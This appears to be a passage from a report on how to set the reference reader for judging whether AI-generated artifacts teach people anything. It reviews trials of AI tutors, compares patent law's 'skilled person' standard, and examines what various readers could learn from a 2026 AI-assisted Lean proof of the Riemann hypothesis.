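effect of the tutor = unaided score after studying with the tutor − unaided score after studying without it

Both groups study the same material, so the difference between their results measures the effect of the tutor, not the learning gain from an artifact. The trials can't show which artifacts would pass, but they suggest how much more people would learn from an artifact with a tutor's help. Researchers usually report the tutor's effect in standard deviations (SD). A rise of 0.25 SD takes a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

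### Practice and exam scores in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested students both with and without the tool at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced without AI, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a guarded version that gave hints but did not reveal the answer. All later took an exam without AI.

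The table shows the results reported in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, scaled so that students who had no AI score 100.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guarded tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Both tools greatly improved students' performance during practice. On the exam, without the tools, students who had used the plain chatbot did worse than those who had never had it, and students who had used the guarded tutor lost their large lead. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reported that students who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so their own assessments would not have revealed the problem.

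It is less clear why the guarded tutor did no good. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest when they realized it would not give them the answers. The trial of the guarded tutor covered one school and a few lessons, and its model is now several generations old. It shows that a large gain with the tool can be followed by a loss once the tool is removed, but not how often this happens.

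*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern among 153 students learning to write proofs, about half of whom got earlier access to AI help. Those students scored 2.56 points higher on homework (p = .036) but an estimated 2.47 points lower on a midterm taken without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the midterm difference runs from −5.60 to +0.66, so the help may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have taught them much.

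### Sierra Leone

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a much more encouraging result from a trial of 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools (Google and Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks guiding questions. For eight weeks, these classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

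An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests before and after the trial. Teachers had instructions not to use Gemini outside the chosen lessons, so the final test measured what students could do without it. The Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others, but the confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anything from very small to very large by the standards of education research. Extra teaching time can't explain the difference, because the Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones. But the pair work and structured lessons may explain part of it, and Google and Fab AI themselves describe the teachers' role as essential.

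Stronger students gained most. If x is a student's starting score, in standard deviations above or below the average, the results imply an effect of roughly

0.258 + 0.195x

A linear fit predicts a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a student who started one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below. The predicted gain falls to zero at about 1.3 SD below average. The linear fit is only an approximation, especially for students far from the average, but the difference between strong and weak starters is statistically significant (p = .002).

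### Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who had fallen behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. Over two school years, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend the sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

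Both groups took the district's regular mathematics test, the outcome measure, under the same conditions and without Khanmigo. The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 SD for students who took part for all of the second year. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on Khan Academy without the tutor produces similar gains, so Khanmigo may have added nothing.

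Nearly all students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practiced, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but use did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that most students do not use it as a tutor.

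### A US university

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half of the 30 instructors, chosen at random, gave their classes a study assistant based on GPT-4o that could search the course materials. Among sections of the same course, access appeared to lower final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10% level.

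Final grades are an imperfect measure of retained learning because they usually combine exams with homework and other coursework, which students could do with the assistant or any other chatbot. Instructors may also have graded differently, and 15 instructors in each group are too few for such differences to cancel out reliably.

A bigger problem, which Bartanen (2026) discusses at length in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, is that only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant even once. If they accounted for the whole effect, they would have had to lose an average of about 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD each, enough to move a middling student into the bottom 1% of the class. A loss that large is not believable. According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the lower grades appeared even among students who had access but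 did not use the assistant.

So the harm, if it is real, must have had another cause. Perhaps students took the assistant as official permission to use other AI tools, or instructors who had it ran their courses differently. Chance may also explain part of it. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. For the choice of observer, the trial is evidence that introducing a tutor may not make a population more capable, but very weak evidence about what people learn when a tutor teaches them.

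### Why the results differ

| Trial | Use of the tutor | Tutor available for the outcome? | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 69% of students had at least 12 hours | No | +0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Median student messaged it on a third of practice days | No | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | About 15% of students used it at all | For coursework, but probably not for exams | −0.37 SD |

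Results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee probably differed mainly because the amount of use differed. In Sierra Leone, lessons consisted of working with the tutor, while in Tennessee students had to decide to ask for help. Use is often low when it is left up to students. LA School Report describes a program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another, instead of the planned two half-hour sessions.

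How much a tutor adds also depends on what learners would have without it. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a tutor can add more there than in Tennessee, where many of the control students had good practice software. The Maryland assistant did little tutoring, because by default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term.

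Universities may get better results when instructors plan how their own courses use AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026), instructors did this, and scores rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on assessments where students could not use AI, mostly supervised exams with pen and paper. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) likewise found that encouraging econometrics students in Chile to use an AI assistant did not improve their grades, but guidance on how to use it did.

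Restrictions on the tutor only partly explain what learners keep. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some university students unrestricted access to an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam, and made others read by themselves first. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD overall, and the unrestricted group did better than the restricted one. The exam carried a reward, so the students had little reason to let the tutor do the work for them.

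Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found a benefit from ordinary AI tools. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI, and then took tests alone. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on factual and conceptual questions. Cheating may explain some of this gap, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, but the advantage was still there a week later. The essays they wrote without AI, which called for higher-order skills, were hardly any better. A filter that tests only recall could therefore miss whether people can apply what they learned from an artifact.

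Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI tutors make people somewhat more capable if people use them and someone has thought about how they should be used.

A steadily rising observer would require better tutors to make people more capable than worse ones do, but most of the trials don't test this because they compare a tutor with no tutor. The Turkish trial did compare two tutors, and the guarded version did better than the plain one. The Hechinger Report describes another exception, by Chung and colleagues, in which all students had the same AI tutor and those who received problems in a personalized order did better on the final exam. The students were volunteers in Taiwan, many with coding experience. Neither study shows what happens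 when the model improves. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro after six weeks, but the trial could not separate their effects. Some of the Tennessee students never asked the tutor anything, so a stronger model would not have helped them.

### The case for raising the observer

If the reference observer stays fixed, operators will reject artifacts that people could now learn. Suppose an operator set the standard by testing novices who studied alone, and a good tutor now lets most novices master a strategy they could not learn before. Because the test predates the tutor, the old standard would keep the strategy from people who could use it.

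The trials support this argument, but they also suggest that the reference observer's level should rise only a little. Suppose readers' scores follow a bell curve and an artifact passes if half the readers master it. If a tutor raises every unaided score by d standard deviations, the artifacts that newly pass are those that a fraction of readers between Φ(−d) and one half could master alone, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z.

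| Source of the estimate | d | Share who must master the artifact alone |
|---|---|---|
| 19-university trial | 0.32 | 37% |
| Sierra Leone | 0.26 | 40% |
| Average of 14 experiments | 0.19 | 42% |
| Tennessee | 0.07 | 47% |

If tutoring had the effect found in Sierra Leone, an artifact that 40% of people can learn unaided would barely pass. If only 10% can learn it unaided, tutoring would raise that to about 15%, and the artifact would still fail by a wide margin. These estimates depend on effects from school lessons carrying over to machine-made strategies and proofs, which nobody has tested. They are also based on only a few weeks or months of tutoring, and someone who had a good tutor for ten years might end up much further ahead.

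The average effect of human tutoring, which Oreopoulos and Low put at about 0.3 SD, gives some idea of what to expect from AI tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. An AI tutor much better than human tutors could raise the observer's ability faster, but the trials have not yet shown one.

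### The case against

One objection to counting what people can do with help, as when non-experts judge work with a model beside them, is that the tool may be absent when they need the skill. They may lose their connection, be unable to pay, or need to check the system that tutors them. The Turkish exam shows how badly this can turn out, and the proof course suggests the same. The objection does not apply to the gains in Sierra Leone or at the 19 universities, which researchers measured after taking the tool away.

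A narrower version of the objection remains. People who learned one artifact with a tutor may keep what they learned but still need the tutor to learn the next one. They would then fall behind as new artifacts arrived if an operator raised the observer and the tutor later disappeared. None of these trials tested whether tutored students had become better at learning new material by themselves. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues came closest. They gave more than 6,000 students practice with or without an AI tutor and tested them about a week later on practiced and unpracticed topics. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the main practiced topic, a marginally significant difference, but did no better on the corresponding unpracticed topic.

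Unequal access is a more serious objection. The Sierra Leone trial provided one device for every two students and stationed someone at each of the 12 schools to charge the devices and fix technical problems. Most schools have no such arrangement. Even with equal access, people benefit unequally. In Sierra Leone the gain depended heavily on the starting score, and Contractor and Reyes found that AI access helped students in the middle of the range but left the top and bottom largely unchanged. Raising the reference observer's level by the average gain would therefore set it too high for the people a novice standard is meant to protect.

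The trials provide less evidence about the loss of skill over time than about any other objection. Contractor and Reyes retested students after one week, as did Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but its main estimates measure growth within each term while the program was still running. A week is long enough to rule out that students were only repeating what they had just read, but an engineer may need to understand a design years after studying it. People who rely on tutors for a long time may also practice less on their own and gradually lose skills they already had.

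### Allowing the tutor during study only

All three objections leave room for a middle course, which is to let people study an artifact with the tutor, test them without it, and raise the observer only as far as retained learning rises. The operator draws two groups from the population the filter is meant to protect. Both have the tutor for the same length of time, but only one studies the artifact, and everyone is tested alone on unseen problems:

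retained gain = unaided score after the artifact and the tutor − unaided score after the tutor alone

The comparison group needs the tutor because a good tutor might teach the subject well enough without the artifact. As tutors improve, the comparison group's score will rise, and some artifacts that used to pass will fail because people can learn the same thing from any tutor.

In the invented scheduling example, novices reached the pass mark on strategy Q only when they had the tutor during the test. Q would fail with a fixed observer and pass with one that kept the tutor throughout. It also fails under the middle course, but would pass once a better tutor raised the retained gain to the mark. The operator does not have to predict how capable people will become, because the test is repeated with new recruits whenever the tutor changes. If people retain less of what they learn, the observer's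 skill level is lowered to match.

The results will depend on whom the operator counts. In Sierra Leone the gain was 0.26 SD for everyone in the chosen classrooms, but an estimated 0.38 SD for 12 hours of use. If the filter protects the general public, the operator should count everyone who was offered the tutor, including those who ignored it, since some of the public will ignore it too. An employer who can require a team of safety inspectors to complete the training could reasonably use the higher figure. To account for unequal access, the operator can include people without a tutor in proportion to their share of the population. The operator can also set separate pass marks for them and for weak starters, so that other people's gains do not hide their failure.

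The time between study and test is harder to choose. A filter cannot hold back every artifact for a year to see whether people still remember it. The operator could test after a week, release what passes, and call back a sample of participants after six months or a year. If most of the gain had disappeared by then, the operator would have to lower the observer again or give people regular practice without the tutor.

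## Patent law: a reference person whose skill can rise with the tools

Patent law has long had to assume how skilled a reader is in fields whose tools keep improving. An inventor who gets a patent publishes how to make and use the invention, and in return may stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited time. Examiners and courts decide whether an invention deserves a patent by comparing it with what an imaginary worker could do. US law calls this worker the "person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means a technical field, and lawyers often shorten this to PHOSITA. European lawyers call much the same figure the "skilled person".

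The idea goes back to *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, an 1851 US Supreme Court case about doorknobs. The inventors had taken a known way of fastening a shank to a knob and used it on clay or porcelain knobs. *Historical Background*, a treatise chapter on the rule, recounts that the court saw no invention in this because it took no more skill than "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" had. Congress wrote the skilled person into the patent statute in 1952.

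### Obviousness and enablement

Patent law uses this person in two tests, one of which is for obviousness. An inventor cannot get a patent if the skilled person would have found the invention obvious before the filing date, given the prior art (roughly, everything relevant that was already public). The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* tells examiners to establish what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. Examiners also weigh outside evidence, such as other people's failure to solve the same problem. Combining familiar parts by known methods is likely to be obvious if the result is predictable.

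The other test, enablement, is whether the patent's description would enable a skilled person to make and use the invention without "undue experimentation". Some trial and error is acceptable, and USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* gives examiners eight factors for deciding how much is too much. They include the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field, the number of working examples and the skill of the ordinary worker.

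Together, the tests come close to the learning gain. The skilled person must be unable to arrive at the invention by ordinary steps before reading the patent, but able to produce it afterward. The first requirement resembles novelty, and the second resembles learnability. The growing history in Hughes and colleagues' definition also has a counterpart, because each published patent joins the prior art and later inventions have to go beyond it. But the law assumes that the skilled person knows and remembers all the relevant prior art, which no real observer does.

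A more important mismatch is that neither test depends on whether the skilled person understands why the invention works. A drug patent meets the enablement requirement if it lets a chemist make the drug and find the right dose, even if nobody knows how the drug acts on the body. The patent's instructions would score badly on a learning-gain test whose unseen problems called for different drugs.

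Broad claims bring the law closer to such a test. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held Amgen's antibody claims invalid for lack of enablement. Amgen had claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of the protein PCSK9 and blocks its effect on a cholesterol receptor. It described 26 by structure, but the claims covered millions, and readers had to screen candidates individually to find more. The Court accepted that a few examples can be enough if the inventor also discloses a general quality that makes the whole class suited to its purpose, since readers could then produce the others. An inventor who claims more than the examples must therefore enable readers to make the rest. A reliable rule for making the antibodies would be enough, even if the inventor did not explain why it works.

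Patent examiners imagine the skilled person, partly from their own technical expertise, rather than giving the description to real engineers to see what they can build. In this report's terms, examiners are proxy observers, and nobody routinely checks their judgments against what people can do.

### How courts set the level of skill

US courts consider five main factors: the type of problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of people who work in the field. Not every factor matters in every case. Meara's *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?* (2002) complained that the Federal Circuit, the main US patent appeals court, had given remarkably little guidance on applying its factors. Mandel, a legal scholar, found the standard for obviousness itself indeterminate.

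The choice of reference person can affect whether a patent is held valid. *Graham Factor (3)*, a treatise chapter on the level of skill, describes an ear-infection case in which the trial court took the skilled person to be a pediatrician or general practitioner, because these doctors usually treat such infections first. The Federal Circuit disagreed and chose someone who develops ear treatments, or an ear specialist with training in pharmaceutical formulations. Using this more expert person as the reference, it held the patent invalid for obviousness. The trial court had chosen from the people who use such treatments, while the Federal Circuit chose from those who invent them. An operator scoring medical artifacts would face the same choice.

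Credentials alone do not determine the skilled person's level of skill. In a 1988 semiconductor case, an examiner defined the skilled person as an engineer or scientist at doctorate level who worked at least 40 hours a week in research or development. The patent office's appeal board rejected that definition, partly because the evidence did not show that the work required a doctorate. The skilled person is not a layperson, a judge, the inventor or a genius in the field.

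Courts can raise the skilled person's assumed ability without any change in tools. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court said the skilled person has "ordinary creativity" and can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. Dzeguze, in *The Devil in the Details*, called this an unwarranted reinterpretation.

European law similarly requires an inventive step, which, as Renner Otto's *Inventio ad hominem?* explains, means that the invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the art. The European Patent Office accepts that this person may be a team, such as a research or production group, if the problem needs several specialties. An invention can then be obvious to a chemist and a software engineer working together, even if neither would have thought of it alone. Likewise, a description can be good enough for the team even if no single reader could follow all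 of it.

### AI tools and the skilled person

The law already takes ordinary tools into account. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, compares AI with computer-aided design, which raised the level of skill in the fields that used it. The association notes that an eighteenth-century engineer was no less intelligent than one today but had less education and much poorer tools.

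The law defines the skilled person as a worker who has limited knowledge and does not innovate. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that this definition will no longer fit ordinary researchers once inventive machines are a standard part of research. More radically, he concluded that the reference should then become a person using such a machine, or just the machine. Unlike the skilled person, an inventive machine can innovate and consider the entire prior art, including work in remote fields. Abbott expected more and more inventions to be obvious by this standard as machines improve, until innovation itself is obvious. He wrote that this would mean "the end of patents, at least as they are now". Perritt (2026), another law professor, also warns that generative AI threatens the patent system by making all inventions obvious.

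Abbott's two versions are very different reference observers. One is a person using a machine, which is an AI-assisted observer, and we can still ask what the person contributes. If the reference is the machine alone, the test involves no human ability, and a description that only another machine could use might count as enabling.

In April 2024 the patent office asked the public for advice. USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put 15 questions, including whether the "person" has to be human, how examiners should find out which AI tools are in common use, and whether those tools change how much experimentation is undue. The replies disagreed about how far the standard should move:

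- CCIA thought that AI would raise the level of skill, but field by field and only where people use it. It argued that the "person" need not be human, though the answer would be the same for a human with access to AI.
- Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) accepted that AI might enhance the person's skill, but wanted examiners to decide case by case under existing law. They should count an AI model only if it was available before the filing date and had learned from nothing published later.
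- AUTM (2024), which represents university staff who patent and license research, insisted on a human and a high bar for any change. It warned against creating a "superhuman PHOSITA" that would make breakthrough technologies unpatentable.
- AIPLA (2024), an association of intellectual property lawyers, asked for more guidance and training for examiners, particularly on AI-generated publications, and for new legislation only if the current law becomes unworkable.

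AUTM's members filed more than 160,000 patents for academic inventors between 2013 and 2022, so they have a clear interest in keeping the bar for patentability where it is. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on that interest, is that people can absorb only so much information, and a tool that can search every field does not give its user the time or knowledge to judge what it finds. The Intellectual Property Owners Association adds that a tool's ability to find a document in a distant field doesn't give anyone a reason to look there.

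In reply, CCIA takes a narrower position than Abbott. It thinks AI makes connections between fields more likely, but would still require an examiner to explain why AI would link two particular fields. For example, a system for modeling impurities in semiconductors might well include information about metals, but is less likely to include anything about making paint. CCIA also points out that an AI system may suggest far more ideas than anyone could try, so an idea would not be obvious just because it appeared somewhere in the output.

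Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era*, a law firm's summary from July 2025, reports another objection. The Innovation Alliance argued that AI should not raise the level of skill because the law already presumes access to all relevant prior art. This is a good answer to the claim that AI raises the level of skill by making searching easier, but a weaker one for tools that combine what they find, write working code or predict the result of an experiment, because such tools add abilities as well as knowledge.

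Baker Botts thought the office might still issue guidance. The office's manual does not yet settle the question. Its section on the level of ordinary skill, on a page last modified in March 2026, lists the same five factors as before and does not mention AI.

### More skill, less explanation

Raising the skilled person's level makes it harder for an applicant to pass the obviousness test but easier to pass the enablement test. The patent office tells examiners that an applicant need not explain what is well known in the field and should preferably leave it out. The description needs less guidance when more is known in the field and when the field is more predictable. Foley & Lardner, a law firm concerned that AI could raise the standard too early, discusses this rule alongside the one for obviousness.

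A simple model shows what follows. Let s be the skill of the reference person, including any tools the law assumes they have. Let d be the difficulty of producing the invention from the prior art, and e the help that the description gives, all on the same scale. The invention is not obvious if s is less than d, and the description is enabling if s + e is at least d. An invention therefore passes both tests when

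s < d ≤ s + e

The shortest description that passes gives help of e = d − s. A reader with skill r can use it only if r + (d − s) ≥ d, which means r ≥ s. So if applicants explain no more than they have to, no one less skilled than the reference person can use the description, whatever the invention's difficulty.

In this invented example, AI tools raise the reference person's skill from 50 to 70, while readers without the tools stay at 50.

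| Difficulty of the invention | Explanation required when s = 50 | Explanation required when s = 70 | What a reader at 50 can reach with the shorter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | None, because the invention is obvious | No patent to read |
| 80 | 30 | 10 | 60, so cannot build it |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 80, so cannot build it |

The reader at 50 could have built all three inventions from their patents under the old standard, but can build neither of the two that still qualify under the new one. If the machine became the reference in both tests, as Abbott's stronger version might allow, s would be the machine's level, and the required explanation could be too short for any human to follow.

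Applicants may explain more than the minimum, and research on expertise reversal shows that a given text does not help every reader equally. The tests may also change at different rates. CCIA expects AI to reduce the experimentation needed in programming, where it can write much of the code. In drug discovery, AI may instead produce many candidates that don't work, which people still have to sort through in the laboratory. AUTM would count an AI tool toward enablement in an unpredictable field only after someone had shown that its results matched or beat those of the field's best real-world method.

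If a computer tool could reliably predict which antibodies bind to PCSK9, skilled people would have much less screening to do, and Amgen's 26 examples might support a broader claim. Someone using the tool could then make the other antibodies without learning anything more about why they bind, but anyone without it would still have to do as much screening as in 2023.

Using the same person for both tests prevents applicants from assuming a capable reader for one and a less capable reader for the other. In *Uber v. X One* (2020), a patent contained no explanation of how to send maps and users' locations from a server to a phone. The Federal Circuit took this omission as a sign that a skilled person could choose among the known methods. An applicant who leaves out a step because AI can supply it may therefore be providing evidence that the step was obvious. However, readers who lack the tool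 still don't get the missing explanation.

### Two levels in a learnability score

An operator who used one reference observer for every purpose and raised its assumed skill would create the same problem. The system would have less incentive to produce artifacts that people without AI could still learn from, or to explain the others to them.

Patent offices have reason to set a high bar, because a patent on something anybody could produce with ordinary tools would let its owner charge everyone else for using it. A filter grants no such right, so an artifact that is obvious to people with AI wastes little more than their reading time. Rejecting the artifact also does more harm than refusing a patent, because people may never see it, whereas an invention too obvious to patent is generally still free for others to use.

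The operator can avoid the problem by setting the level separately for each test. In the example, if explanations had to work for a reader at 50, the required help for the two harder inventions would return to 30 and 50, even if the operator judged novelty at 70. The easiest invention would pass only if the operator judged novelty at 50 too. The explanations would be longer, and people with better tools may find them tedious, so the system could write a short version for them.

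Measuring the retained gain only partly protects unaided readers. The comparison group also has the tutor, so an artifact may fail even though people without a tutor would have learned a lot from it. If the filter is meant to protect those readers as well, the operator needs a second pair of groups that study without the tutor.

The operator could also copy patent law's use of the filing date. A tutor updated after the system produced an artifact may have been trained on that artifact. The comparison group could then learn it from the tutor, and a valuable artifact would seem to teach nothing. To prevent this, the operator should test with a version of the tutor from before the artifact existed.

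For explanations, however, a fixed date would be needlessly strict, because a filter's operator can keep a rejected artifact and test it again when people know more. The patent office notes that a description not detailed enough to be enabling in 1990 might have been enabling in 1996, but an applicant who filed in 1990 cannot benefit from what the field learned later.

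## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: one artifact, several observers

A text that nobody can follow when it first appears may become teachable once the field has learned more. This may now be happening to the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Computers confirmed the proof within a day, but mathematicians were still working to understand it in early December.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the infinitely many zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. This implies that the number of primes up to any point stays close to its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number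 is off by at most about 1.1 million.

### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The release contained a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

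The next day, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. They used four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, had published eight days earlier. The tests check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or only exploits a bug in the checking program.

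Only the first test requires a person to understand mathematics, and it concerns a short definition that experts had vetted before the proof existed. People could become certain that the hypothesis is true by reading a few lines and leaving the other 17 million to computers. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with an AI system, Claude Code. His use of AI matters less than an ordinary referee's would, because several independently written programs check whether each step is valid, and an AI assistant cannot persuade them to accept an invalid one.

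Alpöge wrote in his note that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called that figure a "joke" three days later, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge explained that he could not produce anything readable anyway and had aimed for length.

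The Lean version soon shrank as well. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried deleting unused code, but Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, says that this would have removed only about 8%. Jay also estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but that calculation starts from the figure of 250,000 pages, and starting from 60,000 gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, since compact code packs more into each line.

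### How the argument runs

An illustrated online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and sums it up in three steps.

The first step is a bound on certain sums over the primes. Each sum is centered, which means that it measures how far the primes up to x depart from what one would expect. The proof builds combinations of these sums, written G_P(x), that satisfy

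G_P(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes and ε is any small positive number.

The second step uses this bound to rule out zeros to the right of the line. A zero with real part β would make the sums swing by roughly x^β. If β were 0.6, choosing ε = 0.01 would give a bound of x^0.59. Ignoring constant factors, at x = 10^100 the zero would cause swings of about 10^60, while the bound allows about 10^59. The mismatch grows with x, so such a zero cannot exist.

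The third step is short. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if there are none on its right, there are none on its left.

The guide describes the second and third steps as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound. Citing Alpöge's note, Maier says the argument derives from Stepanov's method for proving a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that vanish to a high order, an idea with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this with a long chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a highly symmetric function on another.

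### A reader with no training

A novice can learn what the hypothesis states. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) explains it to the public in one paragraph about how the primes thin out, and adds that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". But anyone could have learned this in October, because the statement has not changed since 1859, so the proof gives a novice only the news that the statement is true.

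Novices would therefore gain nothing from the proof on a test with unseen problems, so a filter that used them as the reference would reject it. Rejecting it would do little to protect them, because hardly anyone without training will act on a half-learned proof about theta lifts. The crowdworkers, by contrast, seem to have acted on the seven-clause rule after only half learning it.

### Number theorists reading by themselves

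At one line of Lean every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a specialist would need about 24 years to read the original release, about five months to read the readable edition, and about five weeks to read the compact one. Over five days, the proof went from impossible to read to readable but very long, although its five main theorems stayed the same. An operator who had tested the first version on specialists would have rejected it and might have wrongly concluded that the ideas themselves were out of reach.

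Reading time is only a lower limit on learning time, because a person can read every line and miss the idea. The compact edition is a quarter the length of the readable one, but most people would presumably learn more from the readable edition, which has documentation and a navigation guide.

Volunteers found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original archive, or a little over a million lines. Jay reports that the rest builds tools for that argument, including many established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Experts in those theories would find the part covering them obvious and the remainder impenetrable, so they would learn little from either.

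It is also unclear which specialist should count as the reference observer. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, have mastered all of that. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier said in an account from 23 November that nobody could explain it from end to end. A team would be a sensible reference here, as European patent law allows when a problem needs several specialties. An expert on zeta functions could vouch for the second and third steps while others worked on the bound.

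Nobody has measured what any specialist learned from the proof, but a good set of unseen problems exists for testing this. As Maier points out, the result covers only Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians conjecture the same for much broader families. If people who had studied the proof could extend its method to one of those families, or say precisely where it fails, they would show that they had learned more than how to copy it out. The test would have to exclude AI help, since an AI system might find the extension by itself.

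### Number theorists working with AI

Specialists who used AI made faster progress. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with Claude, Codex and Gemini to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. The first version, at 164 pages, appeared one day after the release, and a 265-page version followed a day later.

The guide is still a draft, and Rubinstein is open about what it leaves out. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, (M), and two further estimates, which it derives from published theorems for suitably chosen primes. It reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so it does not prove (M). Rubinstein also identifies what it takes from the Lean version. Two days after a release of this size, the guide is very useful, because a careful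 reader could learn from it how the Riemann hypothesis follows from (M) and what remains to be understood, though not why (M) holds.

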